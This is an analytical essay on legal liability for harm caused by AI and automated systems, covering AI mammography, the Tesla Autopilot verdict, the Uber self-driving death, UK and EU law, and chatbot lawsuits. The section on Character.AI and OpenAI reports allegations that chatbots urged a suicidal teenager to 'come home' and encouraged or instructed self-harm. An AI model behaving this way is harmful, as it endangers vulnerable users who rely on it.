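The difference between software and a contractor would matter if the tumour had been obvious. Some hospitals might let software read certain scans alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in a trial called ScreenTrustCAD, software on its own found 98% as many cancers as the standard pair of radiologists. Suppose the software clears a scan with a tumour that any competent radiologist would have spotted. If a contract radiologist had done that, the hospital would be liable, however carefully it had chosen the contractor.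 But software can't be negligent, and its developer may have taken all reasonable care. On a literal reading, the fifth feature is missing and the patient has no claim under *Woodland*. She could still sue the hospital for its own carelessness in choosing or monitoring the software, but the hospital may not have been careless.

This would be strange, because a hospital could reduce its liability by replacing its contractors with software, even if patients were no safer. Treating the developer as the third party helps only if the developer was careless. It is also doubtful that a company that sells a product has taken the patient into its care, as the fourth feature requires.

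A court could instead ask whether a competent radiologist might have produced the same reading, regardless of who or what produced it. *Woodland* does not go that far, since the judges were thinking about people, but Lady Hale's reasoning points in this direction. For the patient, an obvious tumour that software missed is no different from one that an agency radiologist missed.

Lord Sumption's worry about imposing unreasonable costs on public services is the best argument against such a rule. Software makes different mistakes from people, so it might catch many faint tumours that radiologists miss but overlook a few that they would find easily. The hospital would then pay compensation for the missed tumours and get no credit for the extra ones caught, which could discourage it from adopting a system that saves lives. But hospitals already pay when their radiologists miss obvious tumours,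 and they don't pay less because those radiologists catch difficult ones. The patient's case therefore seems stronger, at least where the software has taken over a job that a person used to do.

### The British review

The uncertainty is already affecting hospitals. In September 2025 the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), launched a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. Its remit included how to distribute liability when patients come to harm, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026). Commissioners agreed at their second meeting that the lack of clarity about liability was a significant obstacle to the use of AI in healthcare, according to the National AI Commission minutes.

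HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that the commission received 761 responses to its call for evidence, and that 73% of respondents disagreed that the existing rules were sufficient. The commission published its final recommendations on 10 September 2026, according to HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026). The commission is advisory, so its recommendations do not themselves change who is liable for a missed tumour.

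The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a separate group of lawyers and judges, has been working on a legal statement about liability for harm caused by AI. The law firm Browne Jacobson notes in *AI in healthcare* that the taskforce has already confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. A patient therefore cannot sue the software, and a court that wanted to apply *Woodland* could not simply treat it as the negligent third party.

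## The Tesla Autopilot verdict: dividing fault between driver and manufacturer

A patient who sues under *Woodland* has to show that somebody was careless, which is difficult when software did the work. American product liability law lets injured people sue a manufacturer for selling a defective product, even if nobody at the company was careless. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury in Miami applied this law to a death involving a driver who was looking for his phone while software steered his car.

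### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, partly to help with the 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo. The car came with Autopilot, which keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle in front. Engineers class Autopilot as a Level 2 system, meaning the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash of 25 April 2019. McGee was using Autopilot on Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road that ends in a T-junction. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car kept steering. About a minute before the crash, a dashboard message warned him that the cruise control would not brake while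 he was overriding it.

Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 150 feet away. The car hit the Tahoe and pushed it into Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was seriously injured.

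McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds away at his speed. He also accepted that stopping at signs was his job, not the car's. But he testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

Tesla had some evidence that McGee was not a careful user. If a driver ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, Autopilot switched itself off, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the trip that ended in the crash. After a strikeout he would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and carry on using Autopilot.

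### What counts as a defect

Until the 1960s, an American injured by a faulty product usually had to prove that the manufacturer had been careless or had broken a promise about the product. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a man was using a home power tool as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. The manufacturer argued that he had waited too long to report a breach of warranty. The Supreme Court of California held that the delay did not matter, because a manufacturer that sells a product knowing buyers will not inspect it for defects is strictly liable if a defect injures someone. The court wanted manufacturers to bear the cost of these injuries because the people who get hurt are powerless to protect themselves.

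Two years later the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts adopt, included a similar rule in section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. The section makes a seller liable for a defective product that is unreasonably dangerous to the user, even if the seller took all possible care. Florida's Supreme Court adopted the rule and extended it to bystanders in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976). In that case, a road grader had reversed into a woman crossing the street. Benavides Leon and Angulo were also bystanders, who had not bought the Tesla or agreed to any of its terms.

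American courts recognise three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a cracked brake pipe in one car.
- A design defect makes every product built to that design unreasonably dangerous.
- A warning defect is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings about a danger.

The plaintiffs alleged all three, and also that Tesla had negligently misled people about Autopilot. The judge dismissed the manufacturing and misrepresentation claims before trial, according to the law firm WSHB, so the jury had to consider only the design and the warnings. (A car is obviously a product, while courts disagree about software sold on its own.)

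Strict liability is less strict for designs than for manufacturing flaws. A cracked brake pipe is defective however carefully the factory checked it, but judging whether a design was safe enough is much closer to judging whether the designers were careful enough.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, sets out the two tests Florida courts use to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe.

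### What an ordinary driver would expect

Tesla's supporters say everybody in 2019 knew a driver had to supervise a system like Autopilot. The plaintiffs pointed to Tesla's public statements. In one commercial, Tesla said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". In 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the car would detect any large object ahead by radar and could probably brake to a complete stop. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, later found the name "Autopilot" misleading because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

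It is not clear that any of this affected McGee. There was no evidence that he had seen the commercial, and he did not think Musk's statements had influenced his decision to buy the car. But he said he had probably watched videos about the car, including one of people driving without their hands on the wheel.

But the test concerns the ordinary consumer, not McGee. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (about 7%) thought the car could drive itself. That suggests most drivers understood that it couldn't, but also that a company selling hundreds of thousands of cars should expect many buyers to think it can.

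The consumer-expectations test is an awkward way to protect bystanders, since Benavides Leon's family had to rely on what buyers expected of a car she had never been in. The risk-utility test suits bystanders better because it includes risks to anyone.

### Whether a better design would have saved her

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have included three features:

| Missing feature | How it might have helped | Main objection |
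|---|---|---|
| Geofencing, which would limit Autopilot to suitable roads | McGee would have had to steer for himself on Card Sound Road | He could still have sped and dropped his phone |
| A camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road | The car could have responded when he looked down | Few cars had one in 2019, and he often ignored warnings |
| Automatic braking for objects outside the car's lane | The car might have slowed down before hitting the Tahoe | It might also brake for no reason and cause a crash behind |

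In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no car on sale in 2019 had all three features, and that none could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. General Motors was already selling two of the features, which weakens the first point. Its Super Cruise system, introduced on a Cadillac in 2017, worked only on mapped, divided highways and used a camera to watch the driver's face.

Florida law also judges a design by the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, which may be ahead of what most manufacturers are selling. Tesla's own manual told drivers to use Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, only on highways and limited-access roads. Since Tesla had already defined this limit and its cars could already detect which road they were on, the company could presumably have had the software enforce it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents,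 had recommended that six carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattentive drivers, but Tesla did not respond.

The argument about braking is less convincing. The plaintiffs' own expert, Alan Moore, never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have come on, and the Chamber's worry about false alarms is reasonable.

Tesla's point about causation is harder to answer. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot, and people drop their phones in every kind of car. Mary Cummings, another expert for the plaintiffs, thought McGee had reached for his phone because he believed the car would make up for his inattention, but she admitted she could not know what he would have done without Autopilot.

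Nobody could know that, but a civil jury only has to decide what is more likely than not, and this one had some evidence. McGee said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Drivers also have a strong reason to look up if their car will drift off the road when they stop steering. A jury could reasonably have gone either way, so it is hard to call the verdict irrational.

### Warnings about obvious dangers

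Manufacturers must warn people about dangers that are not obvious. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that Tesla had no duty to warn anyone in this case because everyone knows that speeding past a stop sign while looking at the floor can kill someone.

The plaintiffs said Tesla had failed to make clear how little Autopilot would do for a driver who looked away. Drivers may not notice this danger because the car performs well the rest of the time. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's capabilities encouraged drivers to trust it, but its controls did not do enough to keep them attentive.

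Tesla's better reply is that it did warn drivers. The manual told them to hold the wheel and always be ready to act, and a similar message appeared each time they turned on Autosteer. The parties disagreed about whether McGee had read the manual. Tesla argued that if he had not, a better manual would have made no difference. That argument works against a claim about the manual's wording, but less well against a claim that Tesla should have put the warning somewhere he would notice it.

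### How the award was calculated

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett.

Under the rule of comparative fault, juries divide responsibility for a harm among those who contributed to it. In Florida, each normally pays only for their own share. Tesla therefore owes

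0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million.

The remaining $86.43 million is McGee's share, which the plaintiffs cannot recover from Tesla. McGee had already settled with them for an undisclosed sum and was not a defendant at the trial. Under the older rule of joint and several liability, which Florida has mostly abolished, the plaintiffs could have made Tesla pay the full $129 million.

No formula assigns percentages of fault to a dropped phone and a missing geofence. The jury found that McGee's inattention and Tesla's design both caused the crash. Kiener would say that McGee and Tesla are each answerable for all of it, much as he says of Carol and Dan. That works for explanations, since both can give a full one, but the plaintiffs should receive the money only once.

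The division would have had a very different effect if the driver had been the victim. If a driver suffered $1 million in losses and a jury divided the fault in the same way, a few states would award the driver $330,000. Most, including Florida since 2023, would award nothing because they bar claims by people who were mainly at fault. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. So a manufacturer may have to pay tens of millions of dollars when a defect kills a bystander, but nothing when the same defect kills the driver.

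The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, against Tesla alone. This required clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Tesla could owe the $42.57 million even if nobody there was to blame, but the jury awarded the $200 million because it judged the company culpable. The jury did not have to say which people at Tesla were culpable, so the award does not solve the problem of many hands.

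### The judge's ruling and the appeal

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). CarComplaints' article *Benavides v. Tesla*, which is hostile to the ruling, reports that she considered the manual's passages about Autopilot closer to instructions than warnings, and thought McGee might have had trouble reading them.

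Tesla had also complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers prejudiced the jury with evidence about Musk, other crashes and missing data. The company told the plaintiffs that some of the crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher retrieved it. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for violations she called deliberate. Whoever was most to blame for the crash, Tesla owed the family an honest account of what its car had recorded, which McGee could not have given them.

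Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of all three states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026. So did several business groups, including the Chamber of Commerce.

On liability, the Chamber argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for including a safety feature. The plaintiffs claimed only that a car with Autopilot needs geofencing and a camera, not that every car does, so Tesla might have avoided liability by leaving Autopilot out. Fortune (2025) reports that other carmakers also fear being held liable when drivers act recklessly. The argument has some force, because a rule that discouraged useful safety features would cost lives. But adding a feature can reasonably create a new duty, just as a hotel that builds a swimming pool then needs a lifeguard.

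The objections to the punitive damages look stronger. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, stresses that the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability, but punitive damages require very serious fault. It argues that such damages are inappropriate when a manufacturer has met industry standards and tried to reduce the risks, and when someone else is mainly to blame.

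It also relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash. A federal court applying Florida law normally has to follow such decisions unless it has good reason to think the state's Supreme Court would disagree. The plaintiffs' best answer is probably that Tesla knew a lot about the danger. Its records showed McGee's repeated strikeouts, and the NTSB had recommended two of the three missing safeguards. Meeting an industry standard proves less when investigators have told the company that the standard isn't enough.

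Even if the court allows punitive damages, it could reduce them. Florida generally limits them to three times the compensation. Judge Bloom applied this limit to the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million, but Tesla's supporters say she should have used only Tesla's share. They cite a tobacco case in which Florida's Supreme Court compared the punitive award with the compensation left after the deduction for fault. The Chamber gives the example of a company that is 1% responsible for a loss of $1 million. Its share would be $10,000, but under the judge's reading it could face $3 million in punitive damages. Tesla also argues that the federal Constitution limits punitive damages to no more than its share of the compensation.

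| Possible outcome of the appeal | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The award stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Limit of three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Limit equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | None | $42.57 million |
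| Tesla not liable | None | None | None |

The court could also order a new trial. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla says a pre-trial agreement separately limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

### The moral crumple zone

Tesla had blamed the driver in earlier lawsuits. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, every fatal Autopilot crash has involved a distracted driver, and in the first such case to reach trial the jury found that Tesla was not to blame.

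In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. She calls this a moral crumple zone because the person absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

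One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly in control, made mistakes that stalled the plane. Years of flying with automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and they had to take over just when the autopilot could no longer work, yet it was easy to blame them.

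McGee is a poor example of someone blamed for a system he barely controlled, since he could have braked at any time and was pressing the accelerator. Careless drivers also made the same mistake long before Autopilot. Elish's idea does explain part of his situation, because people find it hard to keep watching a machine that has done a job well for hours. That is a reason to reduce his share of the blame, but not to remove it.

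The jury also rejected the attempt by Tesla's lawyers to use McGee as a moral crumple zone, someone who would absorb the blame and protect the company. It assigned him most of the fault, but it ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million and imposed punitive damages only on the company.

### The safety driver in the Uber crash

The criminal case that followed a crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits Elish's account much better. In March 2018 a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but the NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone.

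The NTSB also found serious problems with the system. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to allow for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. To prevent false alarms, they had added a one-second delay before emergency braking. They had also disabled Volvo's own emergency brakes whenever the software was driving. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the staff in each test car from two people to one. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

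In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The following year, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was partly to blame. Uber was paying her to watch the road, the brakes worked, and she would probably have avoided the crash if she had been looking. But Uber had given one person the tedious job of supervising a car that rarely needed help, and had removed several protections against the lapse of attention that followed. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, but nobody who made those decisions faced a criminal charge.

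The two cases turned out differently partly because one was civil and the other criminal. The Miami jury could divide the fault between a driver and a company and adjust the payments. Criminal courts do not divide guilt by percentage. Prosecutors have to prove an offence against each defendant separately, and it is much easier to show that one woman looked at her phone than to show which managers made a test programme criminally dangerous. So moral crumple zones seem more likely in criminal cases than in civil ones.

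### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns some responsibility before a crash happens. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The vehicle must also have an authorised self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives.

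The person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, that person generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, for example if it runs a red light. They remain responsible for other things, such as insurance and making sure that children wear seat belts. The car can also signal them to take over, but it must give them enough time to do so. After that time, they are responsible for the driving again, even if they ignored the signal. A licensed operator must oversee journeys in vehicles with no user-in-charge, such as driverless taxis.

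If the company's cars break traffic rules, regulators can fine it, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation, but it does not simply inherit the driver's criminal liability. The company commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information they need, and the manager it has nominated to answer for that information can also be criminally liable. Naming that manager in advance seems sensible after Robodebt, where officials withheld legal advice from an ombudsman and few of them faced consequences.

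An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes it simpler for victims to get compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. A family like Benavides Leon's would not have to spend years proving that the software was defective.

But the 2024 Act would not have helped McGee or Vasquez. Autopilot required McGee to keep watching the road, so it could not have qualified as self-driving, and he would still have been the driver. Vasquez was in a test car whose safety depended on her attention. The Act protects people when the car signals that they can stop watching, but the moral crumple zone is most dangerous for people who must keep watching a machine and rarely have to intervene.

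It does address one cause of that problem. Companies will commit an offence if their marketing is likely to mislead drivers into thinking that a car can safely drive itself without supervision when it is not authorised to. A British regulator would probably have questioned the name "Autopilot".

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of the scheme still depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. Until the full system takes effect, a person behind the wheel of a private car in Britain is legally responsible for driving it.

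## Software as a product: the Character.AI ruling, California's statute and the EU directive

Nobody at the Miami trial doubted that a Tesla is a product. Software used through a website or an app is harder to classify, and an injured person's chances in court can depend on how it is classified. If the software is a product, the person can sue under strict liability. If it is a service, like tax advice, the person normally has to prove negligence. If the harm came from speech, the First Amendment to the US Constitution may block the claim.

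Suppose a man picks a mushroom, checks whether it is safe, eats it and destroys his liver. If he relied on a book, he would struggle to win a case against the publisher, because American courts generally don't treat the ideas in a book as a product. If he relied on a gadget that shines a green light at edible mushrooms, a court would probably treat the gadget as a product and ask whether it was defective. A chatbot that analyses his photograph and outputs "this one is safe to eat" resembles both the book and the gadget.

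SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* traces the reasons for strict liability to California Justice Roger Traynor's opinion in a case about a bottle of Coca-Cola. Traynor argued that manufacturers can anticipate dangers that the public cannot, and can insure against them as a cost of doing business. Neither reason requires a physical product. A chatbot company can test its model in thousands of simulated conversations before release, which no user can do. But if publishers had to pay whenever a reader acted on a bad idea, they would publish fewer ideas of every kind, and the same worry applies to chatbots.

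### The Character.AI case

The best-known American ruling on the question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The facts that follow are the plaintiff's allegations, which Judge Anne Conway had to accept as true at that stage of the case.

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, in April 2023. The app was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes sexually, and felt that he had fallen in love with one based on Daenerys Targaryen. He gave up basketball and spent more time alone. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found the phone and asked the Daenerys character what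 it would think if he came home right then. The chatbot replied with a message urging him to do so. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the app was not a product and that its output was speech.

Conway held that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about defects in it, but not for claims about its ideas or expressions. Other courts had drawn similar lines. One had refused to apply strict liability to the words and pictures in *Dungeons & Dragons* books, while a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product when someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver. The defects Garcia alleged included the lack of an age check and of ways to report problems and exclude indecent content. She also objected to characters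 that imitated people, even typing "Uhm" and insisting that they were real. Conway reasoned that the conversations that hurt Sewell were possible only because of the alleged defects.

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction nonsensical. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that designing an app is a form of expression. He also argues that the lack of an age check cannot be a defect, because the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring one. That last argument became weaker in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages, although the Court's reasoning may not extend to an app that is mostly not pornographic.

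A rough test of Conway's distinction is whether the company could fix a flaw without changing what the characters output. It could add an age check or a button for reporting problems without changing the output, so the distinction works for those. It works badly for the "Uhm", which is part of both the design and the conversation. It works worst for the reply that urged Sewell to come home. That reply is content on any natural reading, but a safer design might have replaced it with a crisis line's number. So Goldman is right about some of Garcia's claims but not all of them.

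### Whose words they were

On free speech, the companies argued that users have a right to receive the characters' words, rather than claiming the words as their own. Conway accepted that the companies could rely on their users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. In her view, the companies had compared the app to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model are speech.

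Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in an earlier social media case. If a platform's owners write a program to remove posts that take a particular position, they have chosen what to express. If they tell an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful" and leave it to work out what that means, it is less clear that any person has made that choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case.

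Goldman replies that strings of words are obviously speech, and that a court could more sensibly ask who is speaking. The companies avoided that question, Goldman points out, by relying on the users' rights. The question is close to that of who is responsible, and FIRE, a free speech group, answers it in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), which argues that a model's output is its developer's protected expression. A developer that adopts this view gains a constitutional defence, but can then hardly treat the reply to Sewell as something the machine came up with by itself. It could avoid this difficulty by disowning the words, but it would then have a weaker claim to the protection that speakers enjoy.

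### What the ruling left open

Conway also let Garcia proceed against Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that engineers had first built the underlying model at Google and that Google had supplied the computing power. Conway relied on Google's alleged involvement in this particular app, and said that using technology similar to what Google had published would not be enough. The ruling is therefore narrower than implied by Goldman's fear that it could make anyone who supplies a model strictly liable for whatever other companies build with it.

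The order decided only that most of the case could continue, and other courts are free to disagree with it. Conway dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia, but allowed the claims for negligence, failure to warn and defective design. A jury would still have had to decide whether the app was defective and whether it caused Sewell's death. According to Legal Newsline, a Character.AI spokesperson told the Florida Record that the judge had not been ready to rule on all the company's arguments. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company settled, so no jury or appeal court considered those arguments.

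### The cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, their complaint alleges that he began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and that it later encouraged self-harm and even instructed him in it. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents rely partly on strict liability, arguing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. This argument uses the consumer-expectations test, which also applied to Tesla.

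OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. That history is relevant because a court that finds ChatGPT to be a defective product must still decide whether the defect contributed to his death. The referrals show that the software responded to signs of danger, but they are also awkward for OpenAI because they show that those signs kept appearing as the conversations continued.

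No court appears to have ruled in *Raine* on whether ChatGPT is a product. In February 2026 a California court grouped *Raine* with other claims so that they could be managed together, making twelve coordinated cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

Another procedural ruling concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A lawsuit in state court is about her death, and one in federal court is about his. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to pause the federal case until the state case was over. The two cases would make a good test of what a product claim adds, because Soelberg used ChatGPT himself and OpenAI can argue about his part in his own death. His mother, like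 Naibel Benavides Leon, was killed by someone else who had been using the defendant's product.

The families may not need to establish that chatbots are products. In an earlier case about social media and teenagers, a California Superior Court judge ruled that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims go ahead. Families suing for negligence have to show that the company was careless, which means finding out what its staff knew. Stan also reports that courts have rejected chatbot companies' attempts to rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. That seems right, since no other user wrote the replies that Adam Raine received.

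More cases are coming. Stan counted over 20 lawsuits against OpenAI in June 2026, when Florida became the first state to sue it. Eight more state attorneys general filed suits on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

### California's ban on blaming the machine

Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

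Defendants had hardly ever tried this defence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) says there were no examples of it succeeding and describes one case in which it failed. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral, that he could claim a discount after the trip. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02 in damages and fees, and said it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page.

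Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, accepted the aim but feared that courts would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's fault. The final text expressly allows evidence on all three. It also leaves the claimant's burden of proof unchanged, so an injured person still has to prove every part of the case.

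Suppose a florist in Sacramento uses a delivery robot that learns its routes, and it swerves into a pedestrian. The florist cannot argue in her defense that the robot chose to swerve. She can still argue that a cyclist pushed it, that no reasonable florist could have foreseen the swerve, that the manufacturer was at fault, or that the pedestrian walked into it while texting. If the jury finds that she took reasonable care, she is not liable for negligence.

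Even in law, the statute answers only part of the argument for a responsibility gap. It stops a defendant from blaming the machine, which fits Sparrow's view that a machine cannot be responsible. But Matthias argued that the gap arises because nobody can foresee or control what the machine does, and a defendant in California can still argue that. Strict liability, where it applies, leaves less room for this argument, because even a careful manufacturer can be liable for selling a defective robot.

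Neither rule settles the moral question. A legislature can decide who pays for the pedestrian's broken wrist and stop a company from disclaiming responsibility for the accident in court, but it cannot make a careful florist morally culpable.

### The EU directive

The European Union has settled by legislation much of what American courts are still deciding. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that companies first put on the EU market, or into service there, after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into their own laws.

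Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and AI developers count as manufacturers. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the contents of an e-book. The EU's Court of Justice had taken the same approach to information in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

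A chatbot that gave the horseradish advice would be a harder case, since its developer could say that the advice was only information. A court would probably still treat the chatbot as a product, though the directive's text leaves some room for argument. The directive's examples of information are fixed files, such as e-books. A chatbot produces its answer by running, and the directive gives the damage that software can cause "through its execution" as a reason for including software.

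### A fire in a rented flat

Suppose that in 2027 a landlord in Ghent installs a new smoke alarm whose software learns to tell cooking from fire. The manufacturer, a Belgian company, updates the software over the internet. The tenant, Ana, often grills fish, and each time the alarm goes off she presses a button marked "not a fire". In 2028 an update gives these corrections more weight. One evening Ana falls asleep with a pan on the stove. The alarm has learned to ignore smoke at dinner time and stays silent, and she burns her hands and arms getting out.

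Ana can sue the manufacturer. The alarm and its software are both products. If the learning happens on the company's servers, that service counts as a component of the alarm. If the company were outside the EU, she could also sue the importer. The directive does not make the landlord liable, but she could still sue him under Belgian law if he had been careless.

She has to prove that the alarm was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety the public is entitled to expect. The court must consider the alarm's ability to keep learning after its sale and how people will foreseeably use it, which includes pressing a button without checking the stove. If a product is meant to prevent damage, the court must also consider whether it failed to do so. The directive gives a smoke alarm as an example of such a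 product. A warning in the manual would not make an otherwise defective alarm safe.

The directive also covers machines that learn, and its position is almost the opposite of Matthias's. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Under the directive, the decision to sell an unpredictable product is a reason for the manufacturer to bear the risk.

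Ana cannot inspect the software, but if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. This might include test results and a record of what the alarm had learned. The court can limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

It must presume that the alarm was defective if any of these is true:

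- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- Ana shows that the alarm broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- Ana shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

An alarm that stays silent in a smoky kitchen looks like an obvious malfunction, but the company might reply that the software was doing what it had learned to do. If technical complexity then makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure, Ana only has to show that a defect is likely and doesn't have to explain how the software works.

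The same goes for causation. Once Ana has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused her burns if they are the kind of harm such a defect typically causes, as burns are when a smoke alarm fails. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions, for example with evidence that Ana was too deeply asleep for any alarm to have woken her in time, or that the fire spread too fast for a warning to help.

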